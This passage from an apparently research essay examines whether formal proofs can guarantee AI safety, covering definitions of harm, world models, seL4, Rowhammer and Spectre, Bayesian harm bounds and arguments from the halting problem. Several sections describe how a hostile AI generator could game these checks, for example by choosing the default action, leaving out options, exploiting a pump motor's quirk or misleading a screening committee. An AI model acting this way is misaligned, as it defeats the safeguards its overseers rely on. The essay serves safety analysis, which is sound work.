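Their definition of "caused" is more permissive than a test of what would have happened without the action. It lets one hold some facts fixed as they actually were while changing the action. They explain why with an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. But the cannonball did not actually kill him. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack counts as the cause of his death.

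Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, put a number on the harm:

*max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))*

They use whichever alternative makes this largest. They find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues found 0% and 10%.

The higher figures seem to come from two groups of patients in the table. Sixteen die under treatment 1 but would have survived under treatment 2, and Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every other option, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, four of whom would have died whatever the doctor did. Those four presumably count as harmed because the allergy killed them before the disease could, as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could.

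Treatment 1 is less harmful under both definitions. But if a regulator approved only treatments that harm at most 5% of patients, treatment 1 would pass under one definition and fail under the other, even though everyone agrees about what happens to each patient.

### Omissions and harms that would have happened anyway

Suppose a patient dies untreated, though a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1 and a passer-by with no duty of care could each have given it. Richens and colleagues would judge the two by different defaults. The doctor's default is to give treatment 1. It would have saved 30 of the 50 patients who die untreated, so the expected harm to a patient who died is 0.6. The passer-by's default is to do nothing, so failing to help counts as zero harm.

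Beckers and colleagues would adjust the default level of well-being. By their account, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. This works less well when two people affect the same victim. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps golf clubs that she could have given to Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had a club. Any default high enough to make Eve's robbery harmful also makes it harmful for Alice to keep her own clubs, unless Alice and Eve have separate defaults.

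Beckers and colleagues also object that the formula can miss harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula compares the doctor's action with itself and yields no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the comparison in this case should be with no treatment. That seems right, but it means that someone has to choose the comparison each time.

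The two groups also disagree about people who would have suffered anyway. Richens and colleagues offer a version of their formula that ignores effects passing through chosen events, which gives the intuitive answer when one threat forestalls another. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller could choose the events to get the result they want. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition by Beckers and colleagues counts some harmless acts as harmful. They give the example of a drowning soldier whose officer doesn't try to rescue him. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead, but if the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot him instead. The soldier would have died either way, yet the definition implies that the officer harmed him, because a rescue would have worked if one holds fixed that the other sniper never fired.

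Two more cases are hard to cover with a single formula. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots a captive, who dies painlessly, which prevents a torturer from killing him slowly. Both cases have the same causal equations, yet intuitively the thief harmed Bob, while some philosophers hold that Alice did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, direct and overall, and that people must decide which they mean. A proof checker can't determine this from the equations alone.

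### What a proof of "no harm" needs

Suppose the hospital settles on the formula from Richens and colleagues. It could then ask an AI that recommends treatments to prove that

*for every patient x: the expected harm of the recommended treatment, according to model M, is at most τ*

To prove this, people must first supply the causal model M, the utility, the default action and the threshold τ. Under the definition from Beckers and colleagues, they would replace the default action with a default utility and add a list of the available options.

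A hostile generator that controlled any of these could make the theorem trivial:

- *The default action.* It could choose whatever action it wanted to take. Compared with itself, any action does zero harm, and the proof takes one line.
- *The default utility.* It could set this to the worst possible value, so that no outcome falls below it.
- *The options.* It could leave out the better ones. Without treatment 2 in the model, the 16 patients whom treatment 1 harmed would no longer count.

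People can disagree about which options were available even when nobody is hostile. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds unless it swerves into a fence. It swerves, and its driver, Bob, is injured. The manufacturer assumed that drivers need ten seconds to react, so its model gave the car only two options, swerving or doing nothing. Under that model, swerving harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

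The causal model is the hardest part to supply, because even a perfect clinical trial doesn't determine it. A trial would show survival rates of 50% untreated and 80% with treatment 2. The patients who died under treatment 2 might all have died without it, or they might all have lived, so the harm could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The same range applies to treatment 1, which has the same survival rate. The 10% figure for treatment 2 relies on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among robust patients and others. Nobody can check this directly, since no patient can be both treated and untreated.

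A cautious hospital could use the upper bound, and Richens and colleagues describe how to calculate one when the model is unknown. But then neither treatment would meet a 5% limit, even though treatment 1 may harm nobody. To prove a tighter bound, the hospital needs to know how the treatments work as well as how often they succeed.

The definitions can still be useful where people agree on the inputs. Richens and colleagues applied theirs to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with no drug as the default. They scored each dose as its benefit minus λ times its harm, where λ measures how much worse it is to cause harm than to withhold an equal benefit. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ at zero and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. They found that a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. Given the model and λ, an AI could prove that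 it had found the best dose, but not that 100 was the right value for λ.

### Disagreements that formal definitions leave open

Beckers and colleagues accept that "reasonable people can disagree" about the default. They regard this flexibility as a strength, because it lets people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life express this as a disagreement about the default. In another of their examples, an automated system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital argues that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the death should be compared only with outcomes that were possible under the policy of using it. A formal definition is useful here because it shows exactly where the family and the hospital differ, but each could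 prove its claim from its own default.

Defaults and utilities also have to be exact numbers, while ordinary ideas of harm are vague. Most people would say that a mild headache after an injection is not really a harm and that a week of migraines is. Someone has to choose a cutoff between them, and two almost identical headaches on either side of it will then count differently in the proof. The result also depends on whose utility the model uses. Beckers and colleagues note that a child who gets no ice cream may be worse off by the child's standards but not by the parent's.

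Harm is harder to define formally when an action affects many people. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious approach, adding up everyone's expected harm, can give the wrong answer. For example, suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The victims of the first are chosen at random, while the victims of the second all belong to a poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would find the second policy much worse.

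Adding up risks raises a similar problem. Suppose policy A is certain to harm one particular person, and policy B gives each of 1,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm. Both policies have an expected harm of one unit. Beckers and colleagues discuss giving probabilities different weights, as people seem to do. If very small risks get double weight, B scores two and looks worse than A. If risks below 1% get zero weight, B scores zero and looks safe. According to Beckers and colleagues, people overweight small risks in some situations and ignore them in others, so observing people's choices won't determine which weights to use.

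A society could settle such questions by vote or by law, as it settles speed limits. The independence claim would then apply to an AI's proofs about the result.

### Substitutes for harm

Because harm is so hard to define, engineers usually specify something simpler that they expect to prevent it.

The simplest substitute is a list of forbidden outcomes. For example, a machine must never run two motors in opposite directions at once, or a pump must never exceed its hourly limit. Each entry is an exact condition, so people can read it and a checker can apply it, but the list covers only dangers that somebody thought of.

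Limits on side effects are meant to cover the rest. They restrict how much a system may change the world beyond its task, whatever the changes are. But someone has to choose how to measure change. If the measure is the number of database records altered, deleting one patient's allergy warning counts as a much smaller side effect than running a routine backup. Someone also has to choose what to measure the change against, and the natural choice is what would have happened without the system. That requires a causal model and a default, which limits on side effects were supposed to make unnecessary.

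A system that tries to keep outcomes steady without making that comparison can behave strangely. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she earns. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never makes the trade by itself, however cautious it is. If cautious enough, it cancels her investment, because it treats the market's ups and downs as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, makes the trade, unless it gives little weight to harm, in which case it scales the investment up.

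Limits on access and resources restrict what a system can use rather than the effects it has. Moon and Varshney's verified layer confines an AI agent to certain files and tools, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that provably works only in a certain place or for a limited time. Engineers can state these limits exactly because they are about machines. The limits also protect against dangers that nobody has imagined, if those dangers require something the system can't get. For example, a program can trigger an unknown bug in a database server only if it can contact the server. The protection therefore depends on taking away abilities that the program might need for its work.

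Engineers can combine all of these in one specification. The hospital might keep the pump off the internet, limit its dose and require a nurse to approve any change to its settings. None of these rules defines harm, but a hostile generator would have to find a way to hurt patients without breaking any of them. A capable system might still find one, as Goodhart's law suggests.

### Screening DNA orders

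Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to operate only with a proof of safety. There are at least two quite different theorems that such a proof might establish:

*for every order s: if the machine makes s, then s contains no sequence on list L*

*for every order s: if the machine makes s, then s is harmless to humans*

A program compares each order with the list and refuses any match, and a proof can show that it does this correctly for every possible order, including those from a hostile AI. The proof needs no biology because the theorem concerns only strings of letters, although experts need a lot of biology to write the list. The theorem also allows the program to accept any sequence that nobody has listed.

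The theorem about harmlessness requires a model of what a sequence would do in a human body. If "harmless" follows Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, the theorem also requires comparing each person's health with what it would have been without the sequence. The theorem can't be stated precisely until someone builds an accurate enough model, and whether anyone could is a question about biology.

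Zac Hatfield-Dodds attacks this version in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a software testing library with about a million users, and says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He points out that nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that a proof would also require quantum chemistry. His more general criticism is that a world model and a specification don't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers worked on *threat modelling*, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about whether it would.

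When another critic raised a similar objection in 2024, Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. He agreed that AI can't yet determine whether a sequence is harmful, but said a synthesiser could reject any sequence without a digital signature from a governing body. Human committees could assess new research, as they already do in high-security laboratories. The theorem to prove would be that the machine makes nothing without a valid signature. This is more cautious than a list of forbidden sequences, because the machine would not make anything that nobody has assessed.

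I find no reason to doubt that such a machine would be valuable.

The committee's decisions would take effect even if a hostile AI had placed the order, and proving this requires only a model of the machine. But much of Hatfield-Dodds's point still holds under this reply, because the proof would only enforce people's judgement about whether a sequence is harmful, and they would need threat modelling to judge well. A misaligned AI that couldn't get past the machine might also try to mislead the committee, and the theorem would not protect against that.

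### Which harms people can specify

People can already define a harm precisely if it consists of an event inside a machine or a formal record. Examples include revealing a secret key, making a payment above an authorised amount, reading a file without permission and making a listed DNA sequence. Defining a key leak, for instance, doesn't require a theory of well-being.

Engineers can specify most physical injuries only through proxies, such as limits on a drug dose, the force of a robot's arm or the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Medical or engineering evidence connects these numbers to injuries. A proxy is most useful where that connection is well understood and holds for nearly everyone. A force limit that protects healthy adults may be too high for a frail patient. For the side effects of a new drug, the evidence may support only a loose upper bound.

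No agreed method exists for formally specifying manipulation, misinformation or the fair distribution of risk. A rule that a chatbot may make only true statements would still allow it to show someone a genuine photograph in a misleading context, and a rule against changing people's minds would forbid it to teach. A developer could pick a formal definition of manipulation and prove that the chatbot never manipulates anyone by that definition, but its users might reasonably reject the definition.

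## The assumptions about the world that a proof rests on

In October 1960 the radar at the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not thought of radar signals bouncing off the moon, so their specification would have left the moon out. The software could have met that specification and still raised the alarm.

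A proof of correctness connects a program to a model of the world. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that there was no theory of how the model connects to the world, and that systems commonly fail at that connection. Every model deliberately leaves things out. A model for calculating drug doses, for example, might include patients' weight but not their taste in music. Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because the proof compares two formal descriptions, a program and a specification, that both depend on the same model.

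Simulations have the same limit, since programmers build them from models. Smith put more trust in long real-world use, during which a system can fail and people can repair it. But nobody can safely gain that experience with a system whose first failure might be a catastrophe. That is the main reason people want proofs about such systems, and also why errors in the model are so dangerous.

### Is program verification impossible?

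In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the stronger claim that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm but can learn how a machine behaves only from experience. One of the people he argued against was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it.

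In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that the field aimed at absolute guarantees about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare's writings did contain that aim. One of the ten, Nancy Leveson, later wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly what Smith had said.

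Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that verification is impossible by noting that if the specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutation works only because such a specification places no requirements on the program. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what produces signals in a machine, and argues that the impossibility claim confuses the two.

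The logician Jon Barwise gave the most useful reply. His *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) treats verification as applied mathematics. A surveyor can apply a theorem about triangles to a field to the extent that the field's boundaries resemble geometric lines. The surveyor usually can't prove that resemblance, but evidence can justify relying on it. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of treating a model as the thing it represents. He also thought that models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know quite well how they work.

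On this view a safety proof can deserve a great deal of trust, but the amount depends on the evidence for a particular model.

### seL4

The best-known test of Barwise's optimism is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that an abstract specification permits everything the kernel's C code can do. The theorem rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

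The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years, while the proof took about twenty, roughly half of them spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. During the proof, the team found 144 bugs in the C code that earlier testing had missed.

Klein and colleagues also listed what they had assumed:

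- The C compiler translates the code correctly.
- About 600 lines of assembly code are correct, as is the code that starts the machine.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) correctly.
- The hardware works as described.

Researchers later proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so the proof no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. They also proved that the kernel can keep programs from passing information to one another, though this proof explicitly excludes leaks through timing. But every version of the theorem has assumed that the hardware works, and researchers later found two ways in which ordinary hardware doesn't behave as such proofs assume.

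### Rowhammer and Spectre

Almost every proof about software assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, which the chip refreshes many times a second. In an effect called Rowhammer, repeatedly reading one row of cells disturbs the neighbouring rows, and a charge may leak away before the next refresh, which flips the bit. Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

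A year later, researchers at Google used the effect to take over a Linux computer with an ordinary program. The program accessed only memory it was allowed to use, but doing so flipped bits in the tables that record which memory each program may use. A proof that no instruction can write to those tables without permission would still have been valid, because no instruction had written to them.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time. A processor guesses the result of a check, runs ahead on that guess, and discards the work if the guess was wrong. Suppose a program checks that a number *i* is within the bounds of a list before it reads entry *i*:

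1. The attacker supplies many valid numbers, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies a number that points beyond the list, at a secret.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret and uses it to choose another memory address, whose contents it loads into the cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards both results, but the loaded data stays in the cache.
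5. The attacker times a series of reads. The fastest one shows which address the processor loaded, and therefore what the secret was.

According to the official description of the processor's instructions, the program never read beyond its list. A proof based on that description is valid, but the description doesn't cover caches or timing. Spectre didn't contradict seL4's theorem about information flow either, because that theorem excludes leaks through timing.

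In a 2024 online discussion, Omohundro cited Rowhammer as a problem that only AI and formal methods could solve. He proposed a formal model of the electrical effect and of every pattern of memory use that triggers it. An AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns. That might well work for Rowhammer, but engineers can add an effect to a model only after somebody has discovered it, and a capable AI might discover the next such effect before people do.

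### Bugs in three verified systems

Most failed assumptions are much less exotic. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Software of this kind lets several computers work on shared data even if messages go missing or arrive in the wrong order. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs:

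| Layer | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocol code | 0 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The verified protocols, which are the hardest part to get right, held up very well. The problems were concentrated where verified code interacted with something the proofs only described, as they were with lean-zip's archive reader and the WPA2 handshake. For example, a proof might assume that the disk saves each record completely, but a computer can lose power while saving one.

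The study's result is encouraging for people looking for bugs, because the connecting code is a small part of the whole. A hostile generator could also use that result to choose where to attack.

### Six grades of world model

Engineers can describe a computer's instructions in full, but many safety claims concern patients, traffic or the economy. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of modelling the world by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

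- *Level 0.* There is no explicit model. Assumptions about the world are hidden in the AI's training data and design.
- *Level 1.* The model is a trained simulator that nobody can see inside. A hospital could ask it what a dose would do to a patient, but not why.
- *Level 2.* A machine-learning system generates causal models with probabilities attached. People test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
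- *Level 3.* The causal models may come from machine learning, but human experts have audited them completely.
- *Level 4.* Somebody has formally proved that the model is a sound simplification of fundamental physical laws.
- *Level 5.* There is again no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

A single proof can mix these levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using Level 5 for sensors, which would mean proving that a system is safe whatever its sensors report, but they don't think anyone could be that rigorous about social behaviour. For the drug pump, engineers might aim for Level 4 for the motor and settle for Level 3 for the drug's effect on the body.

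People have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems. For something as complicated as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to do much of the modeling.

Level 4 is difficult mainly because it requires an enormous amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building the model in layers, just as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. Each layer would need a proof that it doesn't leave out anything important from the layer below. For Rowhammer, an attempt at such a proof would have failed at the step from electric charges to stored bits, revealing the problem.

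### People whom nobody can predict

Many models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would amount to an AGI. They instead propose *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to cover every item on the list.

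The proof about the drug pump already treats nurses this way, and Moon and Varshney's proof treats the AI agent itself this way.

This method works especially well against a hostile AI. If a proof covers every possibility equally, the AI gains nothing by steering events toward an unlikely one. The difficulty is in choosing which possibilities to include. If the model of a road lets pedestrians leap in front of a car at any moment and any speed, no moving car can be proved safe. But if the model allows too little, real people will do things it leaves out. The researchers who verified ACAS X, which advises pilots on avoiding collisions, assumed that aircraft respond correctly to its advice and have no mechanical trouble. Those are sensible starting assumptions, but they exclude some of the situations in which a pilot would most need help.

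### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They say a model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will then be weaker where the model is less reliable. Their simplest example is the bound mentioned earlier. Suppose a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, the model is wrong at the next step with probability at most ε. Then

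*P(the model is right at every step) ≥ (1 − ε) × (1 − ε) × … × (1 − ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ*

If the model is right at every step, the specification holds in the real world too, so the policy is safe with at least this probability. For a drug pump that takes one step a minute:

| Chance of error per step, ε | Steps, n | Running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | About a week | 37% |
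| 0.000001 | 10,000 | About a week | 99% |
| 0.000001 | 525,600 | A year | 59% |

Even an error rate as low as one in ten thousand guarantees very little after a week. The pump may be much safer than the bound suggests, because many errors in the model would hurt nobody, but that additional safety has not been established.

The words "whatever has happened so far" are necessary. If every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one error, at a random point, the chance of an error at any given step is 0.0001, but no run is error-free. An average error rate alone supports only the weaker bound 1 − nε, which is zero here.

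Somebody also has to estimate ε. If the hospital watches the pump for three million steps and the model is never wrong, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, provided the steps are independent and future steps are like the ones it watched. It could collect that much data by running 300 pumps for a week. But conditions can change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make earlier safety records misleading.

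### When the generator chooses the steps

An error rate describes the conditions under which it was measured. The hospital measures its model's error rate while the pump runs the old code, but the bound depends on the error rate under the new code, which the AI wrote.

Suppose the proof relies on a model in which the pump's motor delivers exactly the dose the code commands. The real motor does so unless the dose alternates between zero and a positive amount from one minute to the next, when it delivers 20% too much. Nurses almost never cause that pattern, so the hospital finds one error in a million steps. A hostile AI that has studied the motor could write code that splits requests into small doses and delivers one every other minute. The code never commands more than 10 ml in an hour, and the proof is valid, but the patient can receive 12 ml. The model is now wrong about every dose, and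 the error rate of one in a million doesn't apply to the new code.

Rowhammer is a real example of this. Few ordinary programs read the same row of memory hundreds of thousands of times within a fraction of a second, so a test on ordinary programs would have shown almost no errors. But an attacker who knows that such repeated reads cause errors can cause them deliberately.

More ordinary data won't solve this problem, because a million more uneventful hours would lower the measured rate without limiting what the AI can choose. The hospital could instead make the model cautious enough to cover the errors. If the model allows for the motor delivering up to 1.25 times the commanded dose, the code is provably safe only if it never commands more than 8 ml an hour. The AI then can't make the motor deliver more than 10 ml an hour, whatever commands it chooses. But the hospital must have good evidence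 that 1.25 is the true maximum for every pattern of commands. Evidence about how the motor works is far more useful for this than a record of how it has usually behaved.

### Dickson and Omohundro on what can be modelled

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody will soon have the models of the world needed to prove safety against the AI threats people worry about most. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to guarantee that its software would not fail because of internal bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, and the proof did not address the rest.

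Dickson considers biology much harder. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell, containing two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting what a new virus would do might require simulating years. Even with a perfect set of rules, a simulation would need data on the body's starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

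He also asked how a buyer would know that the machine on the table is the machine in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, so he expects any guarantee about a physical device to require intensive and continuous inspection. (Omohundro's answer involves hardware that detects tampering.)

In reply, Omohundro argued that the fundamental physics is already known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who says that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in everyday life. Together, they are valid up to energies of about 10¹¹ electron volts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. Engineers also have detailed models of gears, bearings and bridges, and they know roughly where those models stop working.

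Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate every detail either. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring. Its total energy E never changes, and the energy stored in a spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance x is ½kx². Since that can't exceed E,

*|x| ≤ √(2E/k)*

for all time. Someone can therefore guarantee that the weight will never hit a wall beyond that distance without calculating where it will be at any moment.

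Such shortcuts aren't available for every system, and Omohundro doesn't claim they are. He wants engineers to design systems whose safety they can prove. He thinks nobody should expose the public to a system if its danger can't be bounded.

### Which level of detail to use

Other participants disagreed about whether knowing the fundamental laws helps. One argued that nobody can calculate what they imply for everyday things such as turbulence. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, take many of their numbers from experiments, and overbuild to allow for effects they can't model. Somebody who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would not know what kinds of ice form under pressure.

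Another participant replied that physicists know what they leave out at each step from particles to materials and why they can leave it out, and that they can check with a more accurate calculation when they need to. This seems a good defence of physics, but he said he probably agreed with the criticism of formal verification. A Level 4 model needs a proof that each approximation is sound, not just physicists' well-founded confidence that it is.

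In 2024, a container ship lost power and hit one of the supports of a bridge in Baltimore, causing the bridge to collapse. Someone in the discussion asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof would be impossibly difficult if it started from basic physics, but trivial if it started from a circuit diagram, because a circuit diagram leaves out power supply failures. No level of detail between the two is obviously correct.

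Omohundro answered that nobody can prevent every physical failure, but engineers can bound the probability of failure, limit the damage and make failures harder for an attacker to cause. For example, he asked why the port had not required tugboats. This approach is sound, but the bound would come from the sort of evidence that engineers and insurers already use.

Omohundro suggested encoding engineers' rules for bridge design in Lean, so that an AI could prove that its bridge follows them. A critic said that he could easily follow every modern rule and still design a bridge to collapse, because the rules are meant for people who want the bridge to stand. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants stronger rules based on more detailed models, with proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

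Omohundro is more persuasive about machines, which engineers can redesign to fit a simple model. They can't do this with viruses or human bodies, and Dickson is more persuasive about those.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model, arguing that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That is true of the models the AI would need, but the AI has to predict only one route to its goal, while a safety model has to cover every route and be simple enough for people to check. For example, an AI might find a harmful virus by understanding a single weakness of the immune system, but a proof that a virus is harmless would have to show that the virus can't exploit any.

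### Bounding harm across many models

A developer who isn't sure which model of the world is right could require the system to be safe under every plausible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) works out what this would guarantee.

They start with a list of theories about the world. Each theory gives a probability for every observation and for harm after every possible action, and each has a *prior*, the probability people assign to it before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns the priors into *posteriors*, which take the data into account. The true theory may lose ground for a while if the data happen to be misleading, but it is unlikely to lose very much. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

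*posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior, at every time*

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. In a fair game, a player who can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 100. If the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior behaves like the player's money, because on average it never grows. The posterior therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 1/100 of its starting value.

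Suppose the true theory has a prior of at least 0.001 and δ is 0.01. With 99% probability, its posterior never falls below 0.00001. A cautious developer can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is at least that high and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. The true theory is almost certainly among them, and if it is, the real probability of harm is no higher than that prediction.

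The difference between this and an average can be large. Suppose three theories about a new drug remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the drug harms the patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.01% |
| B | 4.99% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.01% | 30% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is less than 0.02%, which sounds very safe. The cautious bound is 30%, because theory C is still well above the cutoff. A system that used the bound would reject the drug until further evidence made C much less plausible. It might reject many harmless drugs this way, and somebody would have to find a safe way to gather the evidence.

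Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every time and for every possible action. A hostile generator therefore can't escape it by choosing an unusual action, as it could with an error rate measured on ordinary data. That makes this approach much better suited to an AI of unknown alignment, but the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The true theory is on the list, and people know a minimum value for its prior. If nobody had included a theory in which the moon reflects radar signals, the bound would not have covered the false alarm at Thule.
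- Each theory includes a definition of harm, with all the difficulties that involves.
- Somebody can calculate the posteriors and find the theory with the worst prediction. For realistic lists of theories, the exact calculation is usually far too large for any computer.

The first assumption is open to a milder form of Smith's objection. People no longer have to choose the right model, but they do have to include it in their list. A longer list is more likely to contain it, but each theory then has a smaller prior on average, and the developer has to take seriously theories that are even less plausible.

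Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training large neural networks to estimate the posteriors. More computation would bring the estimates closer to the exact values. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to estimate the harm from another AI's proposed actions and block those that are too risky. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue this research.

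Using a neural network this way adds it to the trusted base. A hostile generator could search for actions whose danger the network underestimates, just as it could search for errors in any other model. A proof checker can confirm the theorem about exact posteriors, but the developer would need another way to determine whether the network's estimates are close enough to those posteriors for a particular action.

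## Which safety statements can be proved about an AI system or its outputs

A developer who relies on a neural network to estimate danger would like a proof that it never greatly underestimates the danger. Some computer scientists have already proved things about neural networks, though only small ones. Others argue that such proofs about advanced AI are impossible in principle, but the impossibility results concern a method that would work for every program, and the developer needs a proof about just one.

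### Why no program can check every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, we could use it to write a program Q that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program stops when given its own text, then runs forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, Q would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

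This *halting problem* is the basis of the argument by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. They imagine a checker that determines whether running a given program would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does the following:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

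The first step harms nobody, so the new program does harm if and only if T stops. A checker that was always right about harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One example is "never commands a dose above 10 ml". The theorem doesn't cover "is shorter than 1,000 lines", because that property concerns the program's text.

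The proof uses the same construction. A program that runs forever without any output either has the property or lacks it. We choose a program G for which the opposite is true, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then behaves like G. Whether the new program has the property depends on whether T stops, so a general test for the property would again solve the halting problem.

### What the theorems leave open

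These theorems rule out a checker that always finishes, is always right and can judge any program. A receiver of proof-carrying code doesn't need such a checker, because it runs only programs that arrive with an acceptable proof and rejects all others, including some that are safe. The proof that the drug pump never exceeds 10 ml an hour took a few lines of induction, and Rice's theorem doesn't affect its validity. Many programs would do the job, and the AI has to find one that it can prove safe.

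Alfonseca and colleagues reject this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. But a system can run any program internally and still have provable limits on its outputs. Suppose a superintelligent program chooses the dose, and the pump then applies the 10 ml rule to it. The proof covers every dose the program could request, so it holds however the program made its choice. The pump would need a time limit in case no answer came. Moon and Varshney's proof about an AI agent's access to files works in the same way.

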